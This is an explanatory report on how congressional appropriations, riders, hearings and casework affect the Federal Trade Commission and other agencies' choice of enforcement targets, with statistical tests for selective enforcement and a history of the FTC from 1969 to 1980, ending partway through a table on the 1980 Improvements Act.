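# How Congress's budget and oversight powers affect which firms regulators pursue

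## What Congress can do to an enforcement agency

The United States Congress writes the laws that govern business and leaves their enforcement to federal agencies, which take complaints, investigate and sue firms, and negotiate settlements. A typical and much-studied example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was founded in 1914 and polices mergers, monopolies and consumer fraud. Congress sets these agencies' budgets, attaches conditions to the money, questions their heads in public, votes on who will lead them and can rewrite the laws they enforce. Some members of Congress also represent the places where the policed firms have their headquarters. Economists and political scientists have argued for half a century over whether this arrangement changes which firms the agencies pursue, and how hard.

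### One year of an agency's money

Under the Constitution no money leaves the Treasury except through "Appropriations made by Law". An appropriation lets an agency spend a stated sum, usually for one fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September. An authorization is a separate law that creates an agency or programme and may suggest a funding level, but provides no money. Most agencies need a new authorization every few years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members of Congress. Congress sometimes misses these deadlines. In *Lawmakers' Preferences for Bureaucratic Discretion* (2009), the political scientist Jason MacDonald gave the example of the Clean Air Act, which Congress had last reauthorized in 1990 and whose authorization had long since expired. Appropriations are a more dependable means of control because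 Congress takes them up every year, even when an authorization has lapsed.

In May 2025, President Trump sent Congress a fiscal 2026 budget request that proposed cutting the FTC's funding by $42.1 million. The agency's chairman reported the cut in the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, the document in which an agency defends its request. According to the National Law Review's *FTC's Proposed Budget Trims Staff* (2025), the cut would eliminate 32 posts in the bureau that pursues consumer fraud and 51 in the bureau that handles antitrust, 25 of them in the offices that receive and challenge mergers. In the House, the request went to the appropriations subcommittee for Financial Services and General Government, which drafted a bill in July. The full Appropriations Committee approved the bill in September at a slightly higher figure.

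| Stage | FTC spending limit | Part paid from general revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 level | $425.7 million | $106.7 million |
| President's request for 2026 | $383.6 million | $58.6 million |
| House committee bill, September 2025 | $388.7 million | $63.7 million |
| Final law, February 2026 | $383.6 million | $58.6 million |

The rest comes from fees, mainly those that merging companies pay when they notify the government of a deal. Even with this income, the FTC depends on Congress, which sets the total the agency may spend.

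Besides setting an agency's funding, an appropriations committee writes a report to go with the bill. The instructions in it, known as report language, are not law, but agency heads usually follow them because they will be back before the same subcommittee within months. In the report on the *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), the House Appropriations Committee told the FTC to give priority to the Take It Down Act, a law against non-consensual intimate images. It also told the FTC to keep investigating unlicensed adoption brokers and to report within 120 days on its enforcement actions against them. The committee asked for a description of every case over unfair or deceptive practices, including the money spent and the evidence of injury, and cautioned the FTC against reading the merger-notification rules in a way that would burden mutual funds.

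Spending riders go into the text of the bill and bind the agency if the bill becomes law. The House committee proposed eight new riders for the FTC. One would bar the agency from spending money to enforce its rule against scams by car dealers, and another would bar it from working with the European, British or Chinese competition authorities on any merger. Riders can last for decades. In 1991 Congress gave the FTC duties concerning banks and similar institutions that lack federal deposit insurance. Those duties have stayed in the statute. Since 1992, however, according to the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, Congress has barred the agency from spending money on some or all of them, with the support of successive administrations, because it lacked the staff and expertise.

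In *Congressional Power over Executive Branch*, MacDonald argues that the rider is an unusually strong tool because it lets Congress review an agency's decisions every year and halt a particular action, with no leeway for the agency. Neal Devins, a law professor, accepts that riders are sometimes necessary but objects to making policy this way because the appropriations process leaves little room to consider a policy fully or even state it clearly.

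Congress then missed its deadline, and a 42-day lapse in funding that began on 1 October 2025 stopped much of the government's work. The lapse ended with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally held agencies at the previous year's funding level until 30 January. After a second lapse of a few days, the president signed the full-year law on 3 February 2026, four months into the fiscal year it covered (Congressional Research Service, *Financial Services and General Government (FSGG) FY2026 Appropriations*, 2026).

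The delay matters to an enforcement agency because money spent under a stopgap counts against the full-year budget once Congress sets it. If the FTC had spent at the old rate for those four months, it would have used $141.9 million and had $241.7 million left for the other eight, so a 10 per cent annual cut would have become a 15 per cent cut in monthly spending. An agency chief who doesn't know the final figure has good reason to put off a lawsuit that will need money for years. Agencies face the same uncertainty now, because the stopgap that began fiscal 2027 runs to 11 December 2026 (McKinnon 2026, *Republicans Preemptively Avoid Midterm Government Shutdown*).

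### Hearings, calls, confirmations and new statutes

Public hearings are the most visible of Congress's other tools. In 2000, after failures of Firestone tyres had killed more than a hundred people, Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to build a system for collecting accident claims from manufacturers by mid-2002. The agency moved slowly, and members of a House subcommittee berated its administrator at a hearing in February 2002. The first phase of the system was complete nine months later.

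Feinstein (2017), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, begins with that episode and then asks how common it is. He collected 14,431 agency "infractions" from inspectors' reports, lists compiled by government auditors and newspaper editorials. He recorded whether Congress held a hearing on each within a year and whether the complaint came up again in the next. Infractions that drew a hearing were 18.5 per cent less likely to recur than similar ones that did not. Part of that gap may come from agencies already inclined to give way, because Feinstein found that committees hold hearings where a threat of legislation is credible. His infractions also cover everything from waste to personnel, and they do not show whether a hearing spared or exposed any particular firm.

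Congress can back a hearing with subpoenas, which order people to testify or hand over documents. The Supreme Court upheld Congress's power of inquiry, "with process to enforce it", in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), a case that arose from an investigation into how officials had run the Justice Department. Witnesses can still refuse to incriminate themselves, and presidents sometimes withhold papers by claiming executive privilege.

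Most contact between Congress and agencies is informal. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) lists formal hearings, informal calls from members and their staff, and casework, which is the help members give constituents who are dealing with an agency. A constituent may be a pensioner with a missing cheque or a company under investigation. Scholars know least about this channel. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that research had explained the laws and procedures of political control far better than individual legislators' decisions to intervene. In *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023), Selin and Moore found that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than earlier scholars had supposed.

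The Senate also votes on the president's nominees to lead most agencies, including the FTC's commissioners, and senators can seek promises from nominees during confirmation. Finally, Congress can change the law to widen or narrow an agency's powers, transfer them to another agency, or abolish the agency. Since 1996, the Congressional Review Act has given members a fast-track procedure for overturning new regulations.

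### Twenty cases out of a hundred

These powers affect which firms agencies pursue only because agencies cannot pursue every violation they find. The FTC's latest request is for 1,183 staff to cover its duties under more than 80 laws. If an official there had 100 possible cases and staff for 20, she would rank them by the harm done, the strength of the evidence and the cost of a trial, and leave 80 unpursued. Many of those 80 would be good cases, and those just above and just below the cutoff would be nearly interchangeable.

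Suppose that one firm just above the line is a large employer in the home state of the senator who chairs the agency's appropriations subcommittee. The official values this case at 10 points and the next on the list at 9. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the senator will retaliate, in which case she expects the agency to lose 30 points' worth of other work. The expected loss from retaliation is 1.5 points, and switching to the next case loses only 1, so she switches. If the case were worth 20 points, she would bring it. In this example, pressure changes her decision only when the two cases are close in value, and she may sincerely believe that she is protecting her other 19 cases.

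The senator in this example has done nothing and may not know that the case existed. An effective threat never has to be carried out, so the public record shows no angry letter and no budget cut, just as it would if the committee took no interest in the agency. MacDonald cites a study by Charles Shipan, which found that between 1947 and 1995 the committees overseeing the Food and Drug Administration influenced its decisions in the periods when they could credibly have introduced legislation to overturn those decisions.

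### Principals, agents and fire alarms

Economists treat the relationship between Congress and an agency as a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a shareholder or legislator, delegates work to an agent who knows more about it and may want something different. The principal cannot watch everything and so relies on rewards and penalties. Here the principals are legislators who want re-election, especially members of the committees with power over the agency, and the agents are officials who want funding and little trouble. Under the strong version of the theory, called congressional dominance, agencies follow their committees' wishes even when Congress seems inattentive, because officials expect to be punished if they do not. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran tested this theory on the FTC of the 1970s, and Terry Moe disputed their interpretation.

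Legislators need to know what an agency is doing before they can punish it for its decisions. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two forms of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, as subcommittees do at annual budget hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions and complain about them, and members respond to the complaints. The political scientist Joel Aberbach later found that Congress also did a good deal of active patrolling through committees' regular informal contacts with agency staff.

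Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints from outsiders, takes members of Congress little effort, but it serves some people better than others. A company learns that it is under investigation when the first demand for documents arrives, and it has lawyers who know which office to call. A customer whom the company has overcharged by a few dollars may never find out, and is unlikely to write to Congress about an investigation that was never opened. Complaints about too much enforcement should therefore reach members more reliably than complaints about too little, unless a rival firm or an organized consumer group presses for enforcement.

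George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) had already used that imbalance to explain regulation in general. Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry may want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitute products or help in fixing prices. In return, it offers political parties the votes and resources they need. The public loses more than the industry gains, but each voter loses too little to make finding out worthwhile. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Limits on four-wheelers were looser where farmers owned many lorries, where the roads were good, and where railways ran long hauls and so had less to fear from road competition. These factors explained about half the variation between states in limits for four-wheelers,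 but only a quarter for six-wheelers.

Stigler's theory predicts that small firms can also win favours from government, because they have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent. Later readers have found him too sweeping, and an essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five weaknesses of his article. The larger gap for this report is that Stigler explains why rules exist and whom they favour, but not why an official would drop a case against one firm in an industry.

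### The agency's advantages, and the case for elected control

Officials have some power in this relationship because only they have read the company's internal emails, and a legislator who wants to argue that a case is weak must rely on what the company has told him. Some scholars conclude that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating power amounts to giving it up. Others think oversight is enough to prevent this. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, took up that dispute, which depends on whether legislators can learn enough from outsiders to check what an agency tells them.

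Agencies also have several bosses, who disagree. The president nominates their leaders and shapes their budget requests, and the FTC's current chairman asks Congress for money to "effectively pursue President Trump's agenda". In Congress, about 90 committees and subcommittees oversee the Department of Homeland Security, and Good Authority's *There's just one Department of Homeland Security* cites research finding that Congress loses influence to the White House as more committees share an agency. Feinstein still recommends overlapping committees, because a single committee out of step with the rest of Congress may decline to hold hearings that the majority would want. Overlap may produce more hearings but less congressional control if the committees want different things.

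There is also a good case for letting politicians influence enforcement. Agencies hold coercive power, and voters cannot remove the staff who wield it. Choosing whether to spend the next million dollars on robocalls or hospital mergers is partly a judgement about what matters, and elected officials are entitled to make that judgement. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that Congress may inquire into the administration of existing laws. Investigators also make mistakes and sometimes abuse their powers, and a small firm's only quick remedy may be a call from a member of Congress. Evidence that Congress influences an agency therefore does not by itself show impropriety.

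### Total effort, case mix and the single firm

Congress can change an agency's total enforcement effort through its budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Act, 2026*, a summary of that year's bill, describes a cut of $439 million in enforcement money for the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, to just under $5.0 billion. Such a cut is public and names no firm, but it may still favor some firms over others. A lawsuit against a very large company can take as many staff as several ordinary cases, so an agency short of money has reason to drop the largest cases first. The FTC is in litigation with Meta and Amazon, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, cited expensive lawsuits when he explained to MLex (2026) why he wanted about $43 million more than Congress had given the agency for 2026.

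Congress can also change the mix of cases without changing the total, for instance by telling the FTC to pursue adoption brokers or by forbidding it to enforce a rule on car dealers. These instructions, too, appear mostly in published text that other members can read and oppose. But an instruction about a category of firms can come close to singling out individual companies. In the same 2025 report, the House committee urged the FTC to report on consolidation among makers of fire engines and ambulances, a market with a limited number of firms.

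Pressure for or against one named firm is the hardest kind to justify because it can lead to selective enforcement, in which a regulator treats similar conduct differently for reasons unrelated to the law or the harm. It is also the hardest kind to detect, because a member of Congress can apply it by telephone, without a rider or a vote, and officials may act in anticipation of a call. Researchers have to look for it in the pattern of cases, by testing whether firms with a committee link fare better than firms without one. The link is usually a headquarters in the state or district of a member who oversees the firm's regulator.

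## How researchers test whether enforcement is selective

A pattern of cases is hard to interpret because a researcher sees only the end of a longer process. The number of firms an agency pursues depends on how many break the law, how many of those violations the agency detects, and how many of the detected violations it decides to act on:

observed enforcement = violations × detection × decision to pursue

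Officials show favouritism when they look less closely at some firms or let them off after looking. If one group of firms breaks the law less often, the agency will bring fewer cases against it without favouring anyone. Outsiders know less about how often firms break the law than about how officials treat them, because undetected violations appear in no record.

A hypothetical agency polices 1,000 firms, of which 200 have a committee link and 800 do not. In one year it pursues 8 of the linked firms (4 per cent) and 64 of the others (8 per cent). Unlinked firms are twice as likely to face a case, which suggests that the agency protects linked ones. But linked firms may break the rules less often, and the researcher doesn't know how many firms in each group broke them.

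| Share of firms breaking the law | Linked violators pursued | Unlinked violators pursued |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of both groups | 8 of 20 (40%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| 5% of linked firms, 10% of unlinked | 8 of 10 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |

The same 72 cases could come from a heavily biased agency or an even-handed one. The share of linked firms that break the law could well be only 5 per cent, because these firms may work in less risky industries or employ more compliance staff. The raw comparison can also understate the favouritism. If protection has made linked firms careless and 20 per cent of them break the law, the agency is pursuing only 8 of 40 violators.

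It is just as hard to tell whether an agency missed a violator or found it and chose not to pursue it. An agency that finds 16 of the 20 linked violators and drops half of them brings eight cases, the same number as one that finds eight and pursues them all.

Most researchers begin with what statisticians call a benchmark test, which compares similar firms after adjusting for size, industry, past offences and other measurable factors. Gaebler and Goel (2024) explain in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that this test misleads when the researcher lacks information that the decision-makers had. For example, an official may have read a company's internal emails when the researcher has only its published accounts.

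Adding more controls can make estimates of selective enforcement more biased. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders refuse loans in certain neighbourhoods to avoid lending to minorities. An analysis that controlled for the borrower's neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, because lenders are using neighbourhood to discriminate. The same problem can arise in enforcement studies. If calls from Congress lead officials to close files early, a researcher who compares only firms under formal investigation excludes the firms that the calls helped.

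### Cases an agency cannot skip

Researchers can avoid the problem of unseen violations by studying decisions that officials have to make. Companies planning a merger above a certain size, for example, must notify the government, which then reviews the deal. *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2017) studies merger reviews for this reason, looking for favouritism in how each review ended and how long it took.

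Although the agency doesn't select these cases, companies still choose which mergers to propose. A firm that trusts its allies in Congress may propose a merger that a firm without allies would not attempt. An impartial agency would then object to more of the connected firms' deals, so an agency that favored those firms could still object to their deals at an average rate. Mehta and colleagues found that companies represented by senior members of the relevant committees were no more likely to merge than other companies. This is some reassurance, but it doesn't show that the two groups' deals were equally harmful. Companies also drop some deals after officials privately warn that they would be refused, and outsiders cannot tell which ones.

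Most enforcement, such as investigations of consumer fraud or false accounts, begins only when an official decides to open a case.

### When a member leaves the committee

If a committee member protects local firms, the protection should weaken when the member leaves the committee. Suppose that after a member leaves, an agency pursues 7 per cent of the firms linked to that member, up from 4 per cent, while the rate for unlinked firms rises from 8 to 8.5 per cent. The unlinked firms lost no representation, so their half-point rise presumably reflects a busier agency. Subtracting it from the linked firms' three-point rise leaves 2.5 points as the estimated effect of the departure, or five extra cases among the 200 linked firms.

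This method, difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the two groups, including a lasting difference in honesty. It also helps to choose between the two rows of the table in the example. If only 5 per cent of linked firms broke the law, there would be ten violators, but the agency is now pursuing 14 firms. The innocent explanation holds only if violations among linked firms happened to jump when their member left.

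The calculation is valid only if the two groups would have moved in parallel had the member stayed. Researchers can check whether the groups did so in earlier years, but not what would have happened afterwards, so the reason the member left matters. Mehta and colleagues counted 54 departures from the House and Senate judiciary committees, which oversee antitrust enforcement, and treated 25 as unrelated to the fortunes of local firms. In 23 of these the member moved to another committee, and in two the member fell ill or died. They excluded election defeats because a weak local economy might both unseat a member and affect local companies. They also excluded departures for private-sector jobs because a lucrative post might be a reward for past favours.

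Even a well-chosen departure can give a misleading result. A member who moves to the Appropriations Committee gains power over the agency's budget, so the firm's political connection may become stronger. A firm that knows it has lost its protector may also start obeying the law, which would hide the effect. The number of departures matters more than the number of firms, because all the firms in a state lose their senator at once. The 25 departures came from 17 states, and a few unusual years in one or two of those states could change the result.

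Another concern is that states with powerful legislators may be unusual in other ways. To address it, researchers use a falsification test, repeating the analysis with committees that have no authority over the agency. If firms linked to the armed services committees did just as well with antitrust officials as firms linked to the judiciary committees, something other than antitrust oversight would have to explain their success. Mehta and colleagues ran this test with other powerful committees and found no effect.

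Some of their substitutes were relevant to antitrust, however. The ranking they used includes the appropriations committees of both chambers, which write the antitrust agencies' budgets, and the commerce committees, which handle the FTC's governing law. The theory of congressional dominance implies that links to members of these committees should matter a good deal. The lack of an effect therefore makes it less likely that powerful states have a general advantage, but it also counts against the view that agencies respond mainly to threats against their budgets.

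### Comparing the cases that go ahead

Another approach looks only at the firms the agency pursued. The economist Gary Becker proposed this "outcome test" for discrimination in lending. If a bank demands better credentials from minority applicants, the minority borrowers it accepts should repay more often. Similarly, if officials want a stronger case before they pursue a linked firm, their cases against linked firms should be more serious on average, or succeed more often.

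Average losses can differ between groups even when officials apply the same standard to both. Suppose officials sue whenever a firm has cost its customers at least $10 million. Their three cases against unlinked firms involve losses of $11 million, $13 million and $15 million, an average of $13 million. The linked firms are larger, and the three cases against them involve $12 million, $30 million and $48 million, an average of $30 million. A researcher who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that officials tolerate larger losses from linked firms before suing. A double standard would show up as a difference between the weakest cases officials were willing to bring against each group, and the averages reveal little about those cases.

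Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) analyzed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the problem could produce misleading results in practice. They proposed estimating the officials' threshold and the spread of cases together. Goel and Gaebler later wrote that this method's results are sensitive to the exact form of the statistical model.

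Gaebler and Goel suggest combining the two simple tests. Suppose the invented agency pursues linked firms less often and also wins more often against them. If linked firms were merely more law-abiding, the agency would bring fewer cases against them, but there would be no reason for those cases to be stronger. Gaebler and Goel proved that at least one of the two tests must be right if, as the strength of the evidence increases, the share of linked firms among all firms with evidence of that strength either never falls or never rises. Under that condition, when both tests give the same result, the result is correct.

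The combined test fails when officials can judge one group much more accurately than the other. For example, linked firms might be mostly listed companies with audited accounts, while the rest are private firms about which little is known. Officials could then tell more reliably which linked firms were guilty, bringing fewer cases against them and winning a larger share without favouring anyone, and the test would wrongly indicate a double standard.

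Small numbers of cases are a more ordinary problem. If the invented agency wins seven of its eight cases against linked firms and 48 of its 64 cases against others, its success rates are 88 and 75 per cent. Losing one more case against a linked firm would make the rates equal. Every test described here has this problem when an agency oversees only a few companies. Agencies also settle many of their cases, and a small penalty may itself be the favour. If an official goes easy on a linked firm in negotiations, the firm's offence looks minor, which makes the outcome test less likely to find bias.

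Studying the timing of cases avoids some of these difficulties. A company that misstated its accounts three years ago did not time the offence around this year's election. If an agency announces fewer cases against linked firms just before an election and more just after it, the firms' own conduct is an unlikely cause. Economists have looked for this pattern in the announcements of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market. Such a pattern shows only delay, and the firm may still pay the full penalty a few months later. Officials might also hold back bad news about any prominent company to avoid swaying an election, so researchers still need to compare linked firms with unlinked ones.

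### Letters to agencies

All of these methods infer pressure from its supposed results. Newer studies examine the pressure directly, using records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal documents. Judge-Lord, Grimmer and Powell (2022), in *The Effects of Shifting Priorities and Capacity on Policy Work*, filed 429 requests and received records of 487,890 contacts from members of Congress to federal agencies. The published version covers the period through 2020 and draws on more than 511,000 records, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Experienced members of Congress and larger staffs improve constituent services* (2026).

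Over 80 per cent of the contacts that members of Congress made with agencies were on behalf of constituents, mostly individuals. Only 7 per cent were on behalf of a particular corporation, but that is about 26,000 of the 371,255 contacts the researchers classified. Members made 24 per cent more contacts after becoming committee chairs, when they had more power over the agencies.

The mix of letters from members of Congress is very different at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves gas pipelines and regulates electricity markets. In *Legislator Advocacy on Behalf of Constituents and Corporate Donors*, Powell, Judge-Lord and Grimmer (2021) found that nearly 45 per cent of the letters the commission received were for individual companies. Letters for ordinary constituents mostly opposed a company's project, while the rest mostly supported a named business. A member who received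 $200,000 from the energy industry's political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign money, was twice as likely to write on a company's behalf as one who received nothing, but no more likely to write for constituents or against a project.

That correlation does not show that the money bought the letters. Energy companies may give to members who already favour pipelines, and the records don't include requests that members turned down. Powell and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and they had not yet studied whether the letters changed the commission's decisions.

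Other researchers have tested whether contacts from legislators change agencies' decisions. Ritchie and You's *Legislators as Lobbyists* (2019) found that the Department of Labor was more likely to reverse an earlier trade or redistributive decision when a legislator asked it to. Gailmard, Ho and Krass's *Congressional Intervention in Agency Adjudication* (2025) provides the most detailed evidence, drawn from about two million veterans' benefits appeals and 79,032 inquiries from members of Congress. The appeals board moved nearly 25 per cent of appeals with an inquiry up the queue, compared with 3.8 per cent of the others.

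Most of that gap is misleading, because members tend to write about appeals that have already waited for years, and the board is more likely to advance old appeals anyway. Gailmard and colleagues therefore paired each appeal that drew an inquiry with a similar one, filed within a month of it and still undecided when the inquiry arrived. They did not match on records of illness or financial hardship, because a member's letter might have put those facts on file, and controlling for them would have repeated the redlining mistake. In the 5,245 pairs, the board advanced 12.4 per cent of appeals with an inquiry and 6.6 per cent of those without. Appeals with an inquiry also reached a decision about 158 days sooner.

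This is good evidence that a letter from a congressional office can influence an official who has discretion. But these offices choose whom to help, and they may pick the most deserving veterans in ways the files do not show. Speeding up a pension claim is also very different from dropping a case against a company, so the finding may not apply to enforcement.

The letters provide less clear evidence on whether committee members get special treatment, which most studies of selective enforcement assume. The board advanced 15.1 per cent of appeals with an inquiry when the veteran's representative sat on the House Veterans' Affairs Committee, compared with 12 per cent otherwise. But Judge-Lord and colleagues point out that the influence Ritchie and You found at the Department of Labor did not depend on committee membership. They also cite a study by Russell Mills and Nicole Kalaf-Hughes in which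 the Federal Aviation Administration was less likely to grant requests from members of its authorizing committee. Mills and Kalaf-Hughes thought the agency was punishing those members for recent budget cuts.

The archives are missing records from agencies central to this subject. As of August 2020, the SEC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and most of the Justice Department's components had not supplied theirs. Some agencies keep careful logs, while others had staff search old emails. Many contacts never reach the office that is supposed to handle them, which one records officer told Judge-Lord and colleagues can happen "if somebody knows somebody".

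A member also has a legal reason to avoid leaving a written record when pressing an agency about an enforcement case. An attempt to influence an agency may be lawful and still give someone grounds to challenge the agency's decision in court, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). A company's rival, for example, could use a letter written on the company's behalf in such a challenge. Melinda Ritchie's book *Backdoor Lawmaking* draws on records of more than 100,000 contacts with ten cabinet departments, including phone calls and meetings as well as letters, according to Ohio State University's *What U.S. legislators do when they can’t pass laws* (2024). However, these records include only the calls and meetings that somebody wrote down.

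### Headquarters as a stand-in for influence

Researchers cannot see most contacts, so they usually use firms' addresses instead. Mehta and colleagues scored each firm by adding up the years its home-state senators and local representative had spent on the judiciary committees. Foot Locker, a shoe retailer headquartered in New York's 8th district, scored 17 in 2007 because Senator Charles Schumer had served nine years and Representative Jerrold Nadler eight. Anthony Weiner's five years on the same committee as Nadler did not count because he represented the neighbouring 9th district.

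Compustat, a standard database of company accounts, gives only a firm's current headquarters, so a researcher who relies on it will match any company that has since moved with the wrong legislators. Mehta and colleagues instead used the addresses recorded at the time of each merger. They also found that 88 per cent of the companies in their sample did most of their business in the state where they had their headquarters.

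Legislators also help companies from outside their districts. Representative Alex Mooney of West Virginia wrote twelve letters to the energy commission for businesses in one two-year Congress, each about a different pipeline project. Powell and colleagues found that most of the companies were based outside his district and several of the projects were outside his state. Another difficulty is that letters may name a subsidiary instead of its parent company. Representative Virgil Goode wrote about Appalachian Power, and a researcher who searched only for its parent, American Electric Power, would have missed the connection.

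Random mislabelling of this kind makes favouritism look smaller than it is. Suppose a quarter of the invented agency's supposedly linked firms have no real tie to the committee member, and the agency pursues them at the ordinary rate of 8 per cent. If it pursues the firms with real ties at 4 per cent, the rate for the whole linked group will be 5 per cent, and the measured gap will be three points instead of four. Other errors are not random. California, New York and Texas account for about 42 per cent of the firms in the merger sample, so one senator's committee seat can change whether hundreds of companies count as linked, and researchers may mistake anything peculiar to Californian industry for the senator's influence.

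### Threats that nobody needs to make

Even with better addresses and complete archives, researchers would miss cases that officials drop because they expect retaliation. A guilty firm whose file an official closed for this reason looks the same in the data as an innocent one, since both have a committee link, no letter and no case.

If officials always guess correctly which members of Congress would retaliate, visible pressure will be concentrated where officials chose not to give way. A researcher who counted letters or hearings might then find more pressure on agencies that defied Congress than on agencies that obeyed it. *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control* similarly argues that committees hold hearings mainly in response to agencies whose preferences differ from their own, because a hearing is unnecessary when an agency already does what its committee wants.

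Departures from committees are valuable partly because an official who feared a member may choose cases differently once that member leaves, even if nobody ever wrote her a letter. But a departure reveals only the protection that one member gave. Officials may be just as cautious with every large company, because they assume any of them could find some member to complain. In an invented example with 200 linked firms and 800 unlinked ones, 10 per cent of each group breaks the law. If the agency is equally cautious with both groups and pursues 40 per cent of violators in each, it pursues 8 linked firms and 32 unlinked ones, which is 4 per cent of each group. Every comparison between linked and unlinked firms would then show even-handed enforcement, even if the agency dropped every other case out of fear of Congress.

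## The Federal Trade Commission, 1969-1980

The theory that agencies follow the congressional committees that oversee them without waiting for orders grew out of research on how the FTC behaved in the 1970s. Over that decade the agency changed from a quiet source of government jobs into one of the most ambitious regulators in Washington, and in 1980 it became the first federal agency to close because Congress had let its funding lapse. Scholars agree on most of these events but disagree about whether senators, presidents or the agency's own officials were behind them.

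### Two critical reports

In January 1969 a team of law students working for the consumer advocate Ralph Nader published a report accusing the FTC of idleness and cronyism. President Nixon asked the American Bar Association for a second opinion. Its committee, led by the antitrust lawyer Miles Kirkpatrick, also criticized the agency harshly in its report of 15 September. In a 1981 article, the law professor Ernest Gellhorn recalled that the committee had rebuked the FTC for bringing trivial cases, many of them about price discrimination. The price discrimination cases came under the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which limits a supplier's freedom to charge competing shops different prices. Congress passed the act to protect small shops from chain stores, but critics thought it mostly kept prices up.

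Nixon appointed Caspar Weinberger chairman and then, within the year, Kirkpatrick himself. The Senate printed the bar association's report in the record of Kirkpatrick's confirmation hearing, so senators had his criticisms in front of them when they voted. The two chairmen removed many of the staff who owed their jobs to political connections.

### Bigger budgets and bolder cases

Democratic senators Warren Magnuson of Washington, Philip Hart of Michigan and Frank Moss of Utah, all members of the Senate Commerce Committee's consumer subcommittee, wanted an active FTC. According to Weingast and Moran's *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), the three held hearings on subjects the FTC later investigated or wrote rules about. Magnuson and Moss also worked for years with a House ally on a law that Congress passed in 1975. It confirmed the FTC's power to issue rules for a whole industry, whereas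 a lawsuit binds only the firm that loses it.

Money followed. Clarkson and Muris (1980), in *Constraining the Federal Trade Commission*, compared what presidents requested for the agency with what Congress provided.

| Fiscal year | Request | Appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $19.9 million | $21.0 million |
| 1973 | $27.1 million | $30.4 million |
| 1976 | $45.6 million | $47.1 million |
| 1979 | $66.5 million | $66.8 million |
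| 1980 | $69.0 million | $67.8 million |

Every year from 1970 to 1979, Congress gave the FTC more money than the president had requested. Prices roughly doubled over the decade, and the agency's budget grew by about half after inflation.

The agency spent the money on larger targets. It brought antitrust suits against the leading cereal makers in 1972 and the eight largest oil companies in 1973, and it investigated insurers, used-car dealers, undertakers, pharmacists and opticians. Weingast and Moran wrote that most of the rules criticized in 1979 had started in Congress or followed its prodding. But some projects began with the agency's own staff. Clarkson and Muris traced the campaign against anticompetitive rules in the professions to a task force under Wesley Liebeler, the FTC's policy director, which recommended in 1974 that the agency override state laws against advertising drug prices.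 The resulting programme's planned budget rose from $580,000 in fiscal 1976 to $1.48 million in fiscal 1979. In 1978 it produced a rule that overrode state bans on advertising eyeglasses.

These projects made a new kind of enemy, because a rule for undertakers affects businesses in almost every congressional district, while an antitrust suit against an oil company affects only a handful of firms. In *The Federal Trade Commission as an Independent Agency* (2015), Kovacic, a former FTC chairman, and Winerman observe that politicians take little interest in weak agencies and try harder to direct an agency as its powers grow.

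### A new subcommittee and a fight over children's advertising

The consumer subcommittee changed almost completely after the 1976 election. Hart retired, Moss lost his seat, and the Senate cut the subcommittee from 14 members to six. Only two of the 1976 members, Wendell Ford and John Durkin, remained in 1977, and each had served two years before the change. The members' average length of service fell from 5.6 years to 1.7.

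Early in 1977 Michael Pertschuk became chairman of the FTC. He had been general counsel and chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, where he wrote much of the legislation the agency now enforced. In the spring of 1978 the FTC proposed a rule to ban television advertising aimed at children too young to understand what an advertisement is for, and advertising to older children for the sugary foods most likely to damage their teeth. Cereal and toy makers, broadcasters and advertising agencies fought it together. A *Washington Post* editorial called the agency a "national nanny". The industry also persuaded a federal judge that Pertschuk had made up his mind in advance and should take no part in the rulemaking, although an appeals court reversed that decision at the end of 1979.

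Gellhorn found that members of Congress were still criticizing the FTC in 1977 for writing its rules too slowly. At Senate hearings in September 1979, they condemned it for overreach. Durkin, who had served on both the old activist subcommittee and its successor, described the hearings and the penalties under discussion as "shock therapy for bureaucrats".

### The closure and the Improvements Act

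The FTC had gone several years without a new authorization because the House insisted on a legislative veto, which would let Congress cancel an agency's rules without the president's signature, and the Senate resisted. By 1980 the agency was running on temporary funding. Agencies had usually kept working through short gaps between appropriations, but on 25 April the attorney general, Benjamin Civiletti, advised that the law required them to stop. The FTC's money ran out five days later. On 1 May it closed for a day and sent about 1,600 staff home before Congress passed another temporary funding bill.

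President Carter signed the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act on 28 May, after threatening to veto a harsher version. The act funded the agency for three years, gave Congress its veto over rules, and protected particular industries.

| Who benefited | What the FTC was doing | What the Act did |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers of toys and sugary food | Writing the rule on children's television advertising | Barred any rule in that proceeding that treated the advertising as "unfair" |
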